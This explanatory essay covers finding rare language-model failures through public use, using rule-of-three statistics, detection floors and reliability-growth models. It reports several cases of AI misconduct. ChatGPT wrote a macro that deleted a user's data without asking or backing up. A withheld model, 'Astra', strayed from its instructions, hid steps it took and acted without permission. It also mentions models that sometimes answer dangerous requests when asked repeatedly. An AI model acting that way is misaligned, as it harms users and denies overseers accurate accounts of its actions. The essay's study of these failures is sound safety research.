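# Public use as a search for rare AI failures: what the number and variety of users can reveal

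## Rare failures and the case for learning from public use

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, replies to almost any text a person gives it. Nobody can try every possible text in advance, so before release a developer tests the model on a sample, using prepared questions, attempts by specialists to make it misbehave, and sometimes a trial with a limited group of users. A model that passes can still behave badly on inputs that weren't in the sample, or on inputs that were but cause trouble only once in a great many answers. Some developers hold that such failures come to light mainly after public deployment, when anyone who signs up or pays can use the model, because millions of people with different languages, jobs and habits then try it on things no tester had thought of.

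The case for learning from public use starts with scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of queries. ChatGPT alone handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier, according to a usage study cited in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026). That is 2.6 million times as many messages in a day as there are questions in a 1,000-question set. By August 2025 the daily count had passed three billion, CNBC reported, as quoted in Slashdot's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users, Up 4x From Last Year*, though that figure may include business accounts that the June figure leaves out.

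Counts of people are more recent than counts of messages. At OpenAI's developer conference in September 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, cited 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) puts the number at more than 1.2 billion in early December, of whom over 100 million pay. If these users write as much on average as users did in August 2025, ChatGPT now receives something like five billion messages a day, though newcomers may well write less than early enthusiasts. Other services add to the total. Google reports a billion monthly users for its Gemini app, according to *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* from the Polish broadcaster TVN24.

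### Failure modes, triggers and rates

A failure mode is a distinct, repeatable way in which a model behaves badly. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), an article on OpenAI's alignment research blog, describes an example from ChatGPT's logs. A user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but the request could have meant either the cells in some columns or the entire rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows, without asking which the user meant or making a backup, and the user reported that all the data was gone. The failure mode is writing destructive code based on a guess about what the user meant. Its trigger, the input or context that causes it, is an ambiguous request to delete something.

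The failure rate is the share of uses in which a given failure occurs, so it means little until we define a use. In July 2025, ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, who sent 18 billion messages a week. That is roughly 26 messages per user each week, or about 1,300 a year at that pace. A failure that occurs once in a million messages therefore affects about one user in 750 over a year, which most people would find more alarming even though both rates describe the same failure.

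Exposure is the number of uses a model has had, in testing or in service. If a model fails in one of every million messages on average, a test of 1,000 messages drawn from ordinary use has about a 99.9% chance of missing the failure. ChatGPT's traffic in June 2025 would have produced that failure about 2,600 times a day, and a one-in-a-billion failure two or three times a day. More exposure lowers the detection floor, which is the lowest failure rate at which a given number of uses has a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

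### Two kinds of rarity

Some failures are rare because their triggers are rare. Suppose a booking website rejects every customer born on 29 February. About one person in 1,461 will be unable to book, however many times they try, until somebody fixes the form.

Other failures are rare even though the input is ordinary. A vending machine takes the same kind of coin all day, and once in 100,000 sales it keeps the money and drops no can. If the customer puts in another coin, he will almost certainly get his drink.

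A language model can fail on the same input only some of the time because it usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question asked twice may get different answers. Jones and colleagues measure this with the elicitation probability, which is the probability that a given input produces the failure on any one try. They found many inputs for which it was above zero but below 1%, including requests for dangerous instructions that the model refused on most tries but sometimes answered usefully when the request was repeated enough times.

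A short formula connects the two kinds. Let q(x) be the share of all messages that consist of the input x, and p(x) the elicitation probability of that input. The failure rate per message is the sum of their products over all inputs:

r = Σ q(x) · p(x)

An input that makes up one message in a million and always causes the failure contributes one in a million to r. The value of r is the same if every input instead causes the failure once in a million answers. We therefore cannot distinguish the two cases by counting failures per message, but they require different searches. A developer who suspects a random fault, like the vending machine's, can search for it by asking the model the same ordinary question a million times, which takes only computing. The booking form's fault depends on a particular input, so repeating a test in which every birthday falls in June will not reveal it. Someone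 has to think of testing a leap day birthday, or wait for a customer who has one.

Public use therefore has its clearest advantage when the trigger is rare and hard to imagine. When an ordinary input causes a failure at a very low rate, a developer can in principle find the failure without users by running the input many times automatically. Many actual failures presumably lie between these cases. A somewhat unusual input causes them some of the time, so finding them depends on both the variety of inputs and the number of repetitions.

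### The argument in four premises

The case for learning from public use needs all of the following to hold:

1. Users give a model more inputs than its testers do.
2. Users give it different inputs from the ones that testers would choose.
3. Somebody notices the failures that result.
4. The developer can correct them before the harm outweighs the lesson.

The usage figures leave little doubt that users of the most popular services send far more queries than testers do. Developers could narrow this gap by spending more, however, because testers no longer write every question by hand. Jones and colleagues had a language model compose 100,000 queries for each dangerous substance in their study, and a developer willing to pay could generate many more. It would be harder to buy 100,000 queries from people who want 100,000 different things, so the case for learning from public use depends heavily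 on how users' inputs differ from testers' inputs.

There is good evidence that users differ from one another. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Among languages with at least a million users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had gained share fastest since July 2023. OpenAI also sorted messages into 53 categories of task and found that people had tried twice as many categories six months after signing up as they had at the start. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) finds that making, analysing or finding images and other media accounts for 7.8% of messages worldwide and more than a tenth in Brazil and Colombia. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* cites an OpenAI product lead as saying that about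 250 million people a week now use the voice features. Spoken inputs can include mumbling and background noise, which a written test set does not contain.

However, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 80% of conversations fall under practical guidance, seeking information or writing. These broad categories hide some variety, since a question about a sick goat and a question about a tax form may both count as practical guidance. But a billion messages are still far from a billion different tests, because many repeat what others have asked. Repetition helps find faults like the vending machine's, but not faults like the booking form's.

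It is much less certain that anybody will notice the failure. Users have one advantage over testers, because they act on the answer and see what happens. The fault in the Excel macro became plain only when the user ran the code and saw the rows disappear; a tester who read the same code might well have approved it. But many users never find out that an answer was wrong, or find out and say nothing. Potts and Sudhof classed 79% of the failures in their sample of conversations as invisible, meaning that the user gave no overt reaction. Developers also see only some of their users' conversations. Sheahan's analysis, for instance, covers only conversations from users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

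Whether the premise about correction holds depends on what the failure does. If ChatGPT irritates people by ending every message with the same offer of further help, another of Sheahan's examples, the company can watch the complaints accumulate and retrain the model with little harm to anyone. But a failure that gives someone a working recipe for a poison gas may do more damage the first time it happens than any later correction can repair.

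### Who makes the case, and who doubts it

OpenAI has argued for learning through release more openly than most. Sheahan gives the reasoning: laboratory testing has limits, and "unknown unknowns" appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use. The accompanying proposal is to have other AI models review past conversations for signs that something went wrong, without giving them a list of faults to look for. Since 2023 OpenAI has also said that it releases new systems gradually to more and more people and uses what it learns to improve them.

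The second practice is staged release, in which a developer opens a model to a small share of users first and widens access in steps. The aim is to find failures while they can harm few people. OpenAI recently widened access in this way to its "dots", personal agents that act without a prompt from the user. Mediasat reports that the company introduced them in September 2026 for its Pro plan and some business plans and extended them to the cheaper Plus plan in December, while the function that lets an agent pay for purchases stayed limited to Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States. Price and computing capacity could explain this sequence as well as caution could. People who pay for the most expensive plan are also not a random sample of a billion users, so a first stage without visible failures is weak evidence about rare triggers among everyone else. Jones and colleagues, most of whom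 work at the AI developer Anthropic, see a similar weakness in small trials. They note that a trial brings test inputs closer to real ones but does not allow for changes in use over time, and that a model may give only safe answers in a small trial and then reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

Companies that make this case also earn money from releasing their AI. According to Mediasat, OpenAI's finance chief said the company takes in $10 billion a quarter. This does not make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to check each premise against evidence beyond the companies' statements.

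Some doubters think nobody needs to wait for public use to learn about rare failures. Jones and colleagues accept that ordinary tests miss these failures, and propose to forecast them. Their method measures how likely each query in a small set is to elicit a given behaviour, then extrapolates from the highest probabilities to a much larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the riskiest query among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. This is impressive for failures that a tester can already name. But the method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and someone must specify the behaviour before measuring it. Such a forecast would help with the vending machine, but would do little to reveal the fault in a booking form whose designers had forgotten about leap days.

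Other critics object on moral grounds that developers should not use the public to test AI systems, however much they learn from it. The person who lost a spreadsheet had asked for help with a chore and had not volunteered to find faults, and the discovery benefited later users and OpenAI. An open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, argued similarly that developers should build powerful AI systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. Defenders of release can reply that no amount of testing yields full confidence, and that a model kept back for years helps nobody in the meantime. Better statistics can settle the empirical part of this disagreement, which is how much harm a failure does before its developer corrects it, but not the question of who may impose that harm on whom.

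### Why the question matters now

This reasoning assumes that developers release their best models, which they may not always do. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, according to Engadget, that OpenAI had cancelled the release of a model named GPT-6.1 Astra over deceptive behaviour. According to TVN24, Astra strayed from its instructions too often, did not always disclose the steps it had taken, and pursued tasks without asking the user's permission; OpenAI instead released GPT-6.1 Sol, which was cheaper and nearly as capable. OpenAI's own tests were enough to catch faults this frequent, but they are much weaker evidence about Astra's rare faults. A developer can also keep using a withheld model internally, where only its own staff and systems use it. If developers come to keep their strongest models internal while AI speeds up the research that produces the next ones, each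 new model will have been used by fewer kinds of people, and for fewer kinds of tasks, than its predecessors were. It may also differ more from those predecessors, so years of public experience with older models would be a poorer guide to how it fails.

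## How many uses it takes to see a failure once

Suppose that a failure occurs in a share p of all uses, and that the outcome of one use has no bearing on the next. The chance that a single use goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that n uses all go well is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is the remainder:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model fails in one message in 1,000, a tester who sends 1,000 messages has only a 63% chance of triggering at least one failure. With 3,000 messages, the chance is 95%.

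The same multiple of three applies at any low rate. A 95% chance of at least one failure means a 5% chance of none, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is about e^(−np), so np is about the natural logarithm of 20, or 2.996. Rounding up gives n = 3/p. A failure that occurs once in a million messages takes about three million messages to find with 95% probability.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, credit it to a 1981 note by T. A. Louis and a 1983 paper by J. A. Hanley and A. Lippman-Hand in the Journal of the American Medical Association. The 1983 paper was aimed at doctors, who may perform an operation many times without a disaster and conclude that it is safe. The rule also works in reverse, so after n uses without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate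 is at most 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, this record was compatible with a rate as high as 0.4% or even 12%. The approximation is good even for small samples, since with 20 patients it gives an upper limit of 15%, compared with an exact value of 14%.

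### What a clean record shows

Hanley and Lippman-Hand gave the example of a dye that radiologists inject to make scans clearer. The old dye causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new one has been given to 167 patients, none of whom had a serious reaction. The rule puts the upper limit for the new dye at 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known rate for the old one. So this result doesn't show that the new dye is at least as safe as the old one. Showing that would take about 2,000 patients without a serious reaction.

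But 1.8% is an upper limit and would be a poor estimate of the actual rate. Winkler and colleagues prefer to start from what doctors already believe, for instance that the new dye probably resembles the old one and is 95% likely to have a reaction rate below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, that starting belief gives a best estimate of 0.022% and an upper limit of 0.11%. When the data contain no failures, however, the result depends heavily on the starting belief. A developer who argues this way about a new AI model has to justify the belief that it resembles its predecessors with something other than the failure-free test.

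People also misread the rule as a forecast. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) warns against treating three as an upper limit on the number of future failures. If the true rate is exactly 3/n, the next n uses will produce three failures on average, and more than three about 35% of the time.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a formula for a better forecast. If an observer starts with no knowledge of a program's failure rate and watches it run for a time t without failing, the chance that it will run for at least as long again without failing is only 50%. In terms of messages, after n messages without a failure, the chance that the next m will also be free of failures is n/(n + m).

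In June 2025, ChatGPT received about 2.6 billion messages a day, or a million every 33 seconds. By the formula, a model that had passed a million realistic tests would have an even chance of failing at least once in its first 33 seconds of such traffic, and about one chance in 2,600 of getting through the first day without a failure. These odds are too pessimistic, because the formula assumes an observer who knows nothing beforehand, whereas developers do know something about their models. Even so, a million clean tests are weak evidence that a model will get through a day of such traffic without failing.

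### Detection floors and the three zones

The table gives the detection floor for five amounts of exposure. The last two rows apply if a single model answers all of ChatGPT's messages at the June 2025 rate, with six months counted as 180 days.

| Exposure | Number of messages | Detection floor, per message |
|---|---|---|
| Typical large test set | 1,000 | 1 in 333 |
| Large automated test | 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 |
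| Very large automated test | 1 million | 1 in 333,000 |
| One day of public use | 2.6 billion | about 1 in 870 million |
| Six months of public use | 468 billion | about 1 in 156 billion |

Testing can find failures more common than about one in 333,000 messages if the tests resemble real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a similar practical limit of one in 200,000 messages for its method of replaying old conversations with a new model.

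Only mass use can reveal failures that occur at rates between one in 333,000 and one in 156 billion. The ends of this range differ by a factor of nearly half a million, so the time needed to see a failure varies widely. At 2.6 billion messages a day, public use has a 95% chance of producing a one-in-a-million failure within two minutes. Reaching the same chance takes a little over a day for a one-in-a-billion failure and almost four months for a one-in-100-billion failure.

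If a failure is rarer than one in 156 billion messages, the developer will probably replace the model before anyone encounters it. That is reassuring about any single failure mode, but many such modes together can still cause failures every day. A thousand failure modes that each occur once in a trillion messages would together cause one failure per billion messages. That would be two or three failures a day, nearly all of a kind nobody had seen before. Ordinary software has a similar problem. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Fixing one such fault after it appears hardly lowers the remaining failure rate.

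The borders between the zones are gradual. A failure ten times rarer than the detection floor has a 26% chance of appearing, and one a hundred times rarer has a 3% chance. OpenAI says a million samples are unlikely to reveal a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations; by the formula, the chance is about 10%.

The detection floor is higher than the smallest nonzero rate that a sample can register. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested OpenAI models on about 100,000 public conversations. One failure in a sample of that size is a rate of 0.001%. But a failure whose true rate is 0.001% has only a 63% chance of appearing in the sample. Sheahan and Carroll note that the true rate must be about 0.003% for that chance to reach 95%.

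### How the borders move

Few models receive all of a service's traffic. If a model handles a tenth of ChatGPT's messages, its detection floor is one in 87 million after one day and one in 15.6 billion after six months. A failure confined to one feature has even fewer chances to appear. If a tool for booking travel handles 1% of ChatGPT's messages, it gets 26 million uses in a day, enough to find a failure that occurs in one of every 8.7 million uses. A staged release that starts with 1% of users has the same one-day floor at that step, if those users send as many messages as everyone else.

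A model may also be in use for less than six months. OpenAI deployed at least four successive models, from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4 Thinking, during the eight months of traffic it analysed (August 2025 to March 2026). At two months per model, the border of the third zone moves to one in 52 billion, even if each model answers every message. If each answers only a tenth of the messages, the border moves to one in 5.2 billion. Less exposure is lost when old models stay available or when a failure mode passes from one model to the next, because exposure then continues to add up.

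Growth in use has the opposite effect. If ChatGPT now receives closer to five billion messages a day, the same period of use reaches failures almost twice as rare. A developer can also move the border between testing and public use. One who pays for 100 million test messages instead of one million reaches failures as rare as one in 33 million. For random faults in ordinary inputs, the middle zone therefore depends partly on the testing budget.

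### Messages, conversations and people

A failure rate per message doesn't show how much the risk differs between people. The average ChatGPT user of 2025 had about a 0.13% chance of encountering, within a year, a failure that occurs once in a million messages. Someone who sends 20 messages a day, or 7,300 a year, has about a 0.7% chance.

Aviation has the same problem with units. Regulators ask for fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 planes would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and that each plane carries many critical systems. They also suggest counting failures per flight when the danger is greatest at take-off and landing, since an hour of level cruising adds little risk. By the same reasoning, a rate per conversation suits a failure that develops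 only over a long exchange. Including thousands of one-line questions in the count would make that failure look rarer, but it would be just as likely for anyone who talks to the model at length.

The conclusion that a trial supports also depends on the unit. If 1,000 people each send a model 26 messages over a week without a failure, the trial covers 26,000 messages and supports an upper limit on the failure rate of about one in 8,700 messages. Counted in people, the limit is one in 333 over a week. The second figure is safer when a failure depends on who the user is, for example when the model handles the user's language badly.

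### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that every use is a fresh draw from everything users might type. Tests often don't meet this assumption. A developer who asks 1,000 questions 1,000 times each collects a million answers, which puts the floor at about one in 333,000 for a fault like the vending machine's. But if the trigger for a fault like the booking form's appears in one message in a million, the chance that any of the 1,000 questions contains it is only about 0.1%.

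Public traffic also contains repetition, and failures that cluster among a few users leave fewer independent chances to see them. In these cases the formula overstates the chance of seeing a failure, and the true detection floor is worse than the table shows. Testers can sometimes do better than the formula predicts by choosing questions that differ from one another, because fewer of those questions repeat what has already been tested.

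The assumption of a constant rate matters mostly for predictions. If the rate of a failure varies from day to day but averages one in a million, long use is about as likely to reveal it as if the rate were steady. But a clean record can be badly misleading about the future. A payroll program that fails only on 29 February can run for almost four years without a fault. OpenAI lists new tools, product changes, world events and the seasons among the reasons why past conversations may not represent future ones. Users may also learn of a trick that makes a model misbehave and start trying it. The estimate 3/n understates the danger if the rate rises and overstates it if users learn to avoid the trigger. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, note that a changing rate requires even more testing than a constant one, since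 testers must estimate it separately for each period of interest.

Finally, the formula treats every failure as seen when it occurs, but failures often go unnoticed. If people recognise only a share d of the failures, it takes 3/(p·d) uses to have a 95% chance of recognising one. If the 79% of failures that Potts and Sudhof classed as invisible were typical, and the developer relied on users' reactions, the floor for one day of public use would worsen from one in 870 million to about one in 180 million. Relying on formal complaints could be far worse. If only one failure in 1,000 led to a report that somebody at the company read, the floor for a day of public use would be one in 870,000, not much better than for a million test messages with a reliable grader checking every answer.

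A grader may also wrongly flag good answers. If it does so once in 10,000 times, it will raise about 100 false alarms in a million messages. A real failure that occurs once in 333,000 messages would add about three more flags.

Winkler and colleagues became interested in such cases after one of them had a newborn daughter, Casey, who tested positive on a blood test for a disorder that affects roughly one child in 250,000. Hers was the first positive result in a screening programme that had given about 13,000 correct negative results. They put the chance that Casey had the disorder at 1.8% using the rule of three's upper limit for the test's false-alarm rate, and at 5.3% using their best estimate of that rate. Either way the alarm was probably false, even though the test had no known false alarms. The first warning from an AI monitor with a similar record deserves the same caution.

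### Reliability too high to demonstrate

Decades ago, engineers worked out what this arithmetic means for software that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this limit has a mean time to failure of ten billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait an average of more than 1.1 million years to see it fail. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought that budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

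They allowed an exception for systems that can be tested much faster than they are used. If a system receives only one input a day in service, but a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. A language model is closer to this exception than a flight computer is, because its developer can run many copies at once and most users send it only a few messages a day.

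Yet even ChatGPT's traffic falls far short of what the aviation standard would require. To meet the ten-hour target, a flight computer that handles ten inputs a second may fail on only about one input in 360 trillion. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 1,080 trillion inputs without a failure. At its June 2025 rate, ChatGPT would need more than 1,100 years to receive that many messages.

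Repairing faults as they appear has diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini describe tests of a command and control system in which engineers recorded 130 failures. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The most frequent faults tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find, and repairing each one removes less of the remaining risk.

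Engineers have also tried to reach very low failure rates by combining several imperfect programs. If three programs written by separate teams each fail once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, a system that takes a majority vote among them should fail about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so programs written separately still tend to fail on the same ones. A developer who adds a safety filter to a language model can't multiply the two failure rates to get the combined rate either, because an unusual request may cause both to fail.

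Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even if engineers achieved such extreme reliability, they wouldn't know it until the product had been in use for a very long time. They still held this view in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), but objected to readers who had turned their argument into a fixed numerical limit. They wrote that cheaper computing had made much longer tests possible, but had also made other doubts more important, such as whether the testing equipment could recognise a wrong output.

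Their 1993 paper describes how to avoid needing such proof by designing the surrounding system so that nobody depends on the software being extremely reliable. British nuclear guidelines took this approach by telling designers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms had to supply the rest of the protection. About 30,000 demands without a failure are enough to support a claim of one in 10,000 at 95% confidence, and testers can run that many before the plant opens.

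## Why the variety of users matters as well as their number

The rule of three treats each message as an independent random sample from everything that anyone might type. In practice, each user sends many messages, mostly about their own work and in one or two languages. A failure triggered by a user's circumstances can therefore recur for that user while most others never see it.

Suppose one user in 10,000 works in a context that triggers a failure, such as a pharmacist who pastes in prescriptions written in Burmese, and the model fails once in 100 messages in that context. If these users write as much as everyone else, the failure rate across all users is 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one in a million messages. Ten million people sending one message each would then have a 99.995% chance of triggering the failure at least once.

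Now suppose that the developer keeps the model for internal use, and that 5,000 employees send 2,000 messages each. The total is again ten million. Let the employees be a random sample of all users, so that each has a 0.9999 chance of working outside the context. The chance that all 5,000 work outside it is

0.9999^5,000 ≈ e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61

In that case the failure cannot appear, however much the employees write. If even one of them works in the context, the failure is almost certain to appear, because the chance that 2,000 such messages all go well is 0.99^2,000, or about two in a billion. The probability of seeing the failure is therefore about 39%.

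In general, let u be the number of users, m the number of messages each of them sends, c the share of users who work in the context, and f the failure rate per message within it. Then

P = 1 − [1 − c · (1 − (1 − f)^m)]^u

As m grows, P rises toward a limit of 1 − (1 − c)^u. The table applies the formula to the same failure with different numbers of people.

| Users | Messages per user | Total messages | Chance of at least one failure |
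|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2,000 | 10 million | 39% |
| 5,000 | 20,000 | 100 million | 39% |
| 30,000 | 333 | 10 million | 94% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 10 million | 99.8% |
| 10 million | 1 | 10 million | 99.995% |

The chance of finding a rare failure doesn't visibly change when the same employees send ten times as many messages, but it rises from 39% to 94% when six times as many people send the same total number of messages.

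The average rate also understates how often the failure happens to the people it affects. If it affects one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, that is 120,000 people. At 26 messages a week, each of them would encounter the failure about once every four weeks.

If a model has many such failure modes, its developer is in a worse position than one would expect from the 39%. With 1,000 of them, each with the same rates as before but in a different context, the 5,000 employees would find about 393 and miss 607. Once the developer had fixed the 393, the same employees could send another ten million messages without a failure, and the rule of three would put the upper limit on the failure rate at one in 3.3 million messages. Among the public, the remaining 607 failure modes would together cause one failure in about 1,650 messages, roughly 2,000 times that limit.

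Real employees are not a random sample of users either. An AI company presumably employs far more programmers than pharmacists, so it would do better than 39% on failures that affect programmers and worse on most others. Its staff can pretend to be other people, but somebody has to imagine the context first.

### Many failure modes at once

Failure modes also differ in how often they occur. The residual failure rate is the combined rate of all modes that nobody has yet found and fixed, and how it falls depends on the distribution of the individual rates.

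A failure mode with rate r per use has a chance of about e^(−rt) of not appearing in t uses. If the developer fixes it the first time it appears, its expected contribution to the residual failure rate is r · e^(−rt). This is tiny both for a frequent failure, which has almost certainly appeared by then, and for a very rare one, which seldom occurs even while it remains. The contribution is largest when r = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et), with e ≈ 2.718.

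Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, use this to set a limit that holds whatever the failure rates of the individual faults are. A program that starts with N faults has an expected failure rate of at most N/(et) after t uses. With 100 faults and a million uses, the limit is about one failure in 27,000 uses.

To go from a limit to an estimate, we need an assumption about the rates. Suppose that they lie evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that there are as many failure modes with rates between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 as between one in a million and one in ten million. The number of modes with rates between r and r + dr is then k · dr/r for some constant k, and each tenfold band contains k · ln 10, or about 2.3k, modes. Adding up their contributions gives the residual failure rate:

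E(t) = ∫ r · e^(−rt) · (k/r) dr = k ∫ e^(−rt) dr = k/t

New failure modes turn up at the rate E(t), because each one counts as new only when it first appears. The number found, F, therefore grows by k/t per use, which adds up to

F(t) = k · ln t + constant

Ten times as much use cuts the residual failure rate to a tenth but reveals only another 2.3k failure modes, the same number as the previous tenfold increase. Both results hold as long as the band of rates extends well above and well below 1/t.

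With ten failure modes in each tenfold band, k is about 4.3. The residual failure rate is then one in 230,000 after a million messages and one in 230 million after a billion. At ChatGPT's June 2025 traffic, users would find ten new failure modes between the ends of day 1 and day 10, ten more by day 100, and another ten by day 1,000, nearly three years after release.

Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, derived the same law with an argument borrowed from thermodynamics. They start from the fact that testers remove bugs at the rate at which tests fail. They show that the failure rate multiplied by the number of tests, t, therefore cannot exceed a constant k, which is smaller than the initial number of bugs, N₀. They then argue that in a large system this product stays close to its maximum for a long time, from when tests far outnumber bugs until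 the tests begin to exhaust the possible inputs. Over that range, the failure rate is about k/t and the number of bugs left is about N₀ − k log t. Their argument implies that rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, which the derivation above assumes.

Brady and colleagues' upper limit on the failure rate, k/t, is more certain than the claim that large systems stay near it. If a thousand bugs each caused failures at the same rate r, the overall failure rate would fall exponentially once testing had gone well past 1/r uses, and would soon drop far below k/t. Brady and colleagues accept that small systems with few bugs behave this way. For large systems, they cite measurements of IBM's mainframe software, which fit the 1/t law well. According to lecture slides from Colorado State University (2020), a model by Musa and Okumoto, in which the number of faults found grows logarithmically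 with testing time, has also predicted well.

An even spread of language models' failures across the frequency bands is a convenient guess, and other distributions are possible. Bishop and Bloomfield note in a later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, that earlier research pointed to a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The first tenfold increases in use would then find more failure modes than later ones. It would be more worrying if rarer modes were more numerous. If each band held about three times as many modes as the next more frequent band, ten times as much use would cut the residual failure rate only to about a third.

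The derivation also assumes that the developer notices and fixes each failure immediately. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that their upper limit is d times as high if a fault has to cause d failures before anyone diagnoses it. Invisible failures raise the residual failure rate in the same way if the developer relies on users' reactions.

Developers often repair a language model by training it further, which can also change its behaviour on unrelated inputs. In Bishop and Bloomfield's model, use before a repair gives no evidence about a fault that the repair introduces, so the count of uses for that fault starts again from zero.

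### The cost of each new discovery

Computer security has direct evidence of this slowdown. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied fuzzers, programs that look for faults in other software by feeding it huge numbers of partly random inputs. They ran fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. With the same fuzzer and the same time limit, each new vulnerability required an exponential increase in the number of machines. Adding machines was much more effective for finding known vulnerabilities again. On a set of programs that Google uses to compare fuzzers, 512 machines would cut the average time to expose the same vulnerabilities from five hours and 40 minutes to under a minute.

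Böhme and Falk simulated most of these machines by dividing the times recorded in long runs, assuming that twice as many machines do the same work in half the time. Real machines lose some time coordinating with one another, so discovery would take more machine time than they calculated.

In their illustration, Google's fuzzers have stopped finding bugs, so the company runs 100 times as many machines for a month and finds five new critical ones. After Google fixes these, an attacker who uses another 100 times as many machines would find at most five more.

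Böhme and Falk explain the pattern with a simulation in which the bugs' chances of discovery were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, from certainty down to about one in four billion. With 1,000 bugs, each doubling of the number of machines added about the same number of discoveries. With a single bug, each doubling roughly doubled the chance of finding it, until discovery became likely. They present the simulation as an explanation rather than a proof, and say their law does not hold when there is only one bug or when all bugs are equally likely to appear.

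This weakens the argument from the number of users alone. If a service grows from 100 million users to a billion users of the same kinds, its daily exposure rises tenfold, but the extra use reveals only one more band of failure modes in the same period.

Different kinds of users matter more, because they increase k. Brady and colleagues conclude that k is proportional to the size of the range of inputs that testers cover, provided the software was initially equally good across that range. If there are ten failure modes per band, as in the earlier example, and the most frequent one occurs once in ten uses, a billion uses would reveal about 80 failure modes. A second billion from the same kinds of users would add three. But if the original billion were split evenly between two groups whose uses had nothing in common, and each group met as many separate failure modes as the other, the total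 would be almost 160.

Actual users overlap much more than this, since the same arithmetic failure can affect both a pharmacist and a programmer. But doubling the range of uses without increasing the number of messages also doubles the residual failure rate, and a wider public finds more failures partly because it is exposed to more of them.

### When the kind of use changes

Brady and colleagues write that a tester's measurements give "virtually no further information" about how the software is likely to perform for a customer who uses it differently. In their experience, a debugging team makes rapid progress and then slows down, but the next tester often finds several important bugs quickly. They therefore recommend that different people test at the same time rather than one after another, so that each finds bugs more often.

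The "Murphy's law" in the title of Brady and colleagues' paper is that testing removes only the minimum number of bugs needed for the software to pass its tests. The other bugs remain, and a change in use can trigger them later. They compare the software to a species that has adapted to its surroundings but still carries many genetic defects that make no difference there. When the climate changes, some of those defects begin to matter.

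Bishop and Bloomfield imagine a program with several separate modes of use, each with its own share of the faults. Whenever people start using a new mode, the failure rate jumps, because using the other modes did not reveal the new mode's faults. The rate falls again as people find those faults, which produces a saw-tooth pattern over time. The program becomes as reliable as you would expect from its total use only after people have used every mode for a long time.

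The size of such a jump depends on how lopsided the earlier use was. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, gives the example of a small program with a common part and two branches, each ten lines long. In testing, 99% of runs take the first branch and 1% take the second. If customers then use both branches equally, the upper limit on the failure rate rises 17-fold, almost entirely because of the rarely tested second branch. If testers instead divide their runs equally between the branches, a later shift to lopsided use doesn't raise the limit.

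Bishop calls this "fair" testing. It divides the effort by the amount of code to check rather than by how often people will use that code, on the assumption that every line is equally likely to contain a fault. Loops and shared routines make fair testing hard to achieve even in ordinary programs, and a language model has no separate lines of code for each kind of request. A developer could still apply the principle by testing rare languages and occupations far more than their share of traffic would justify.

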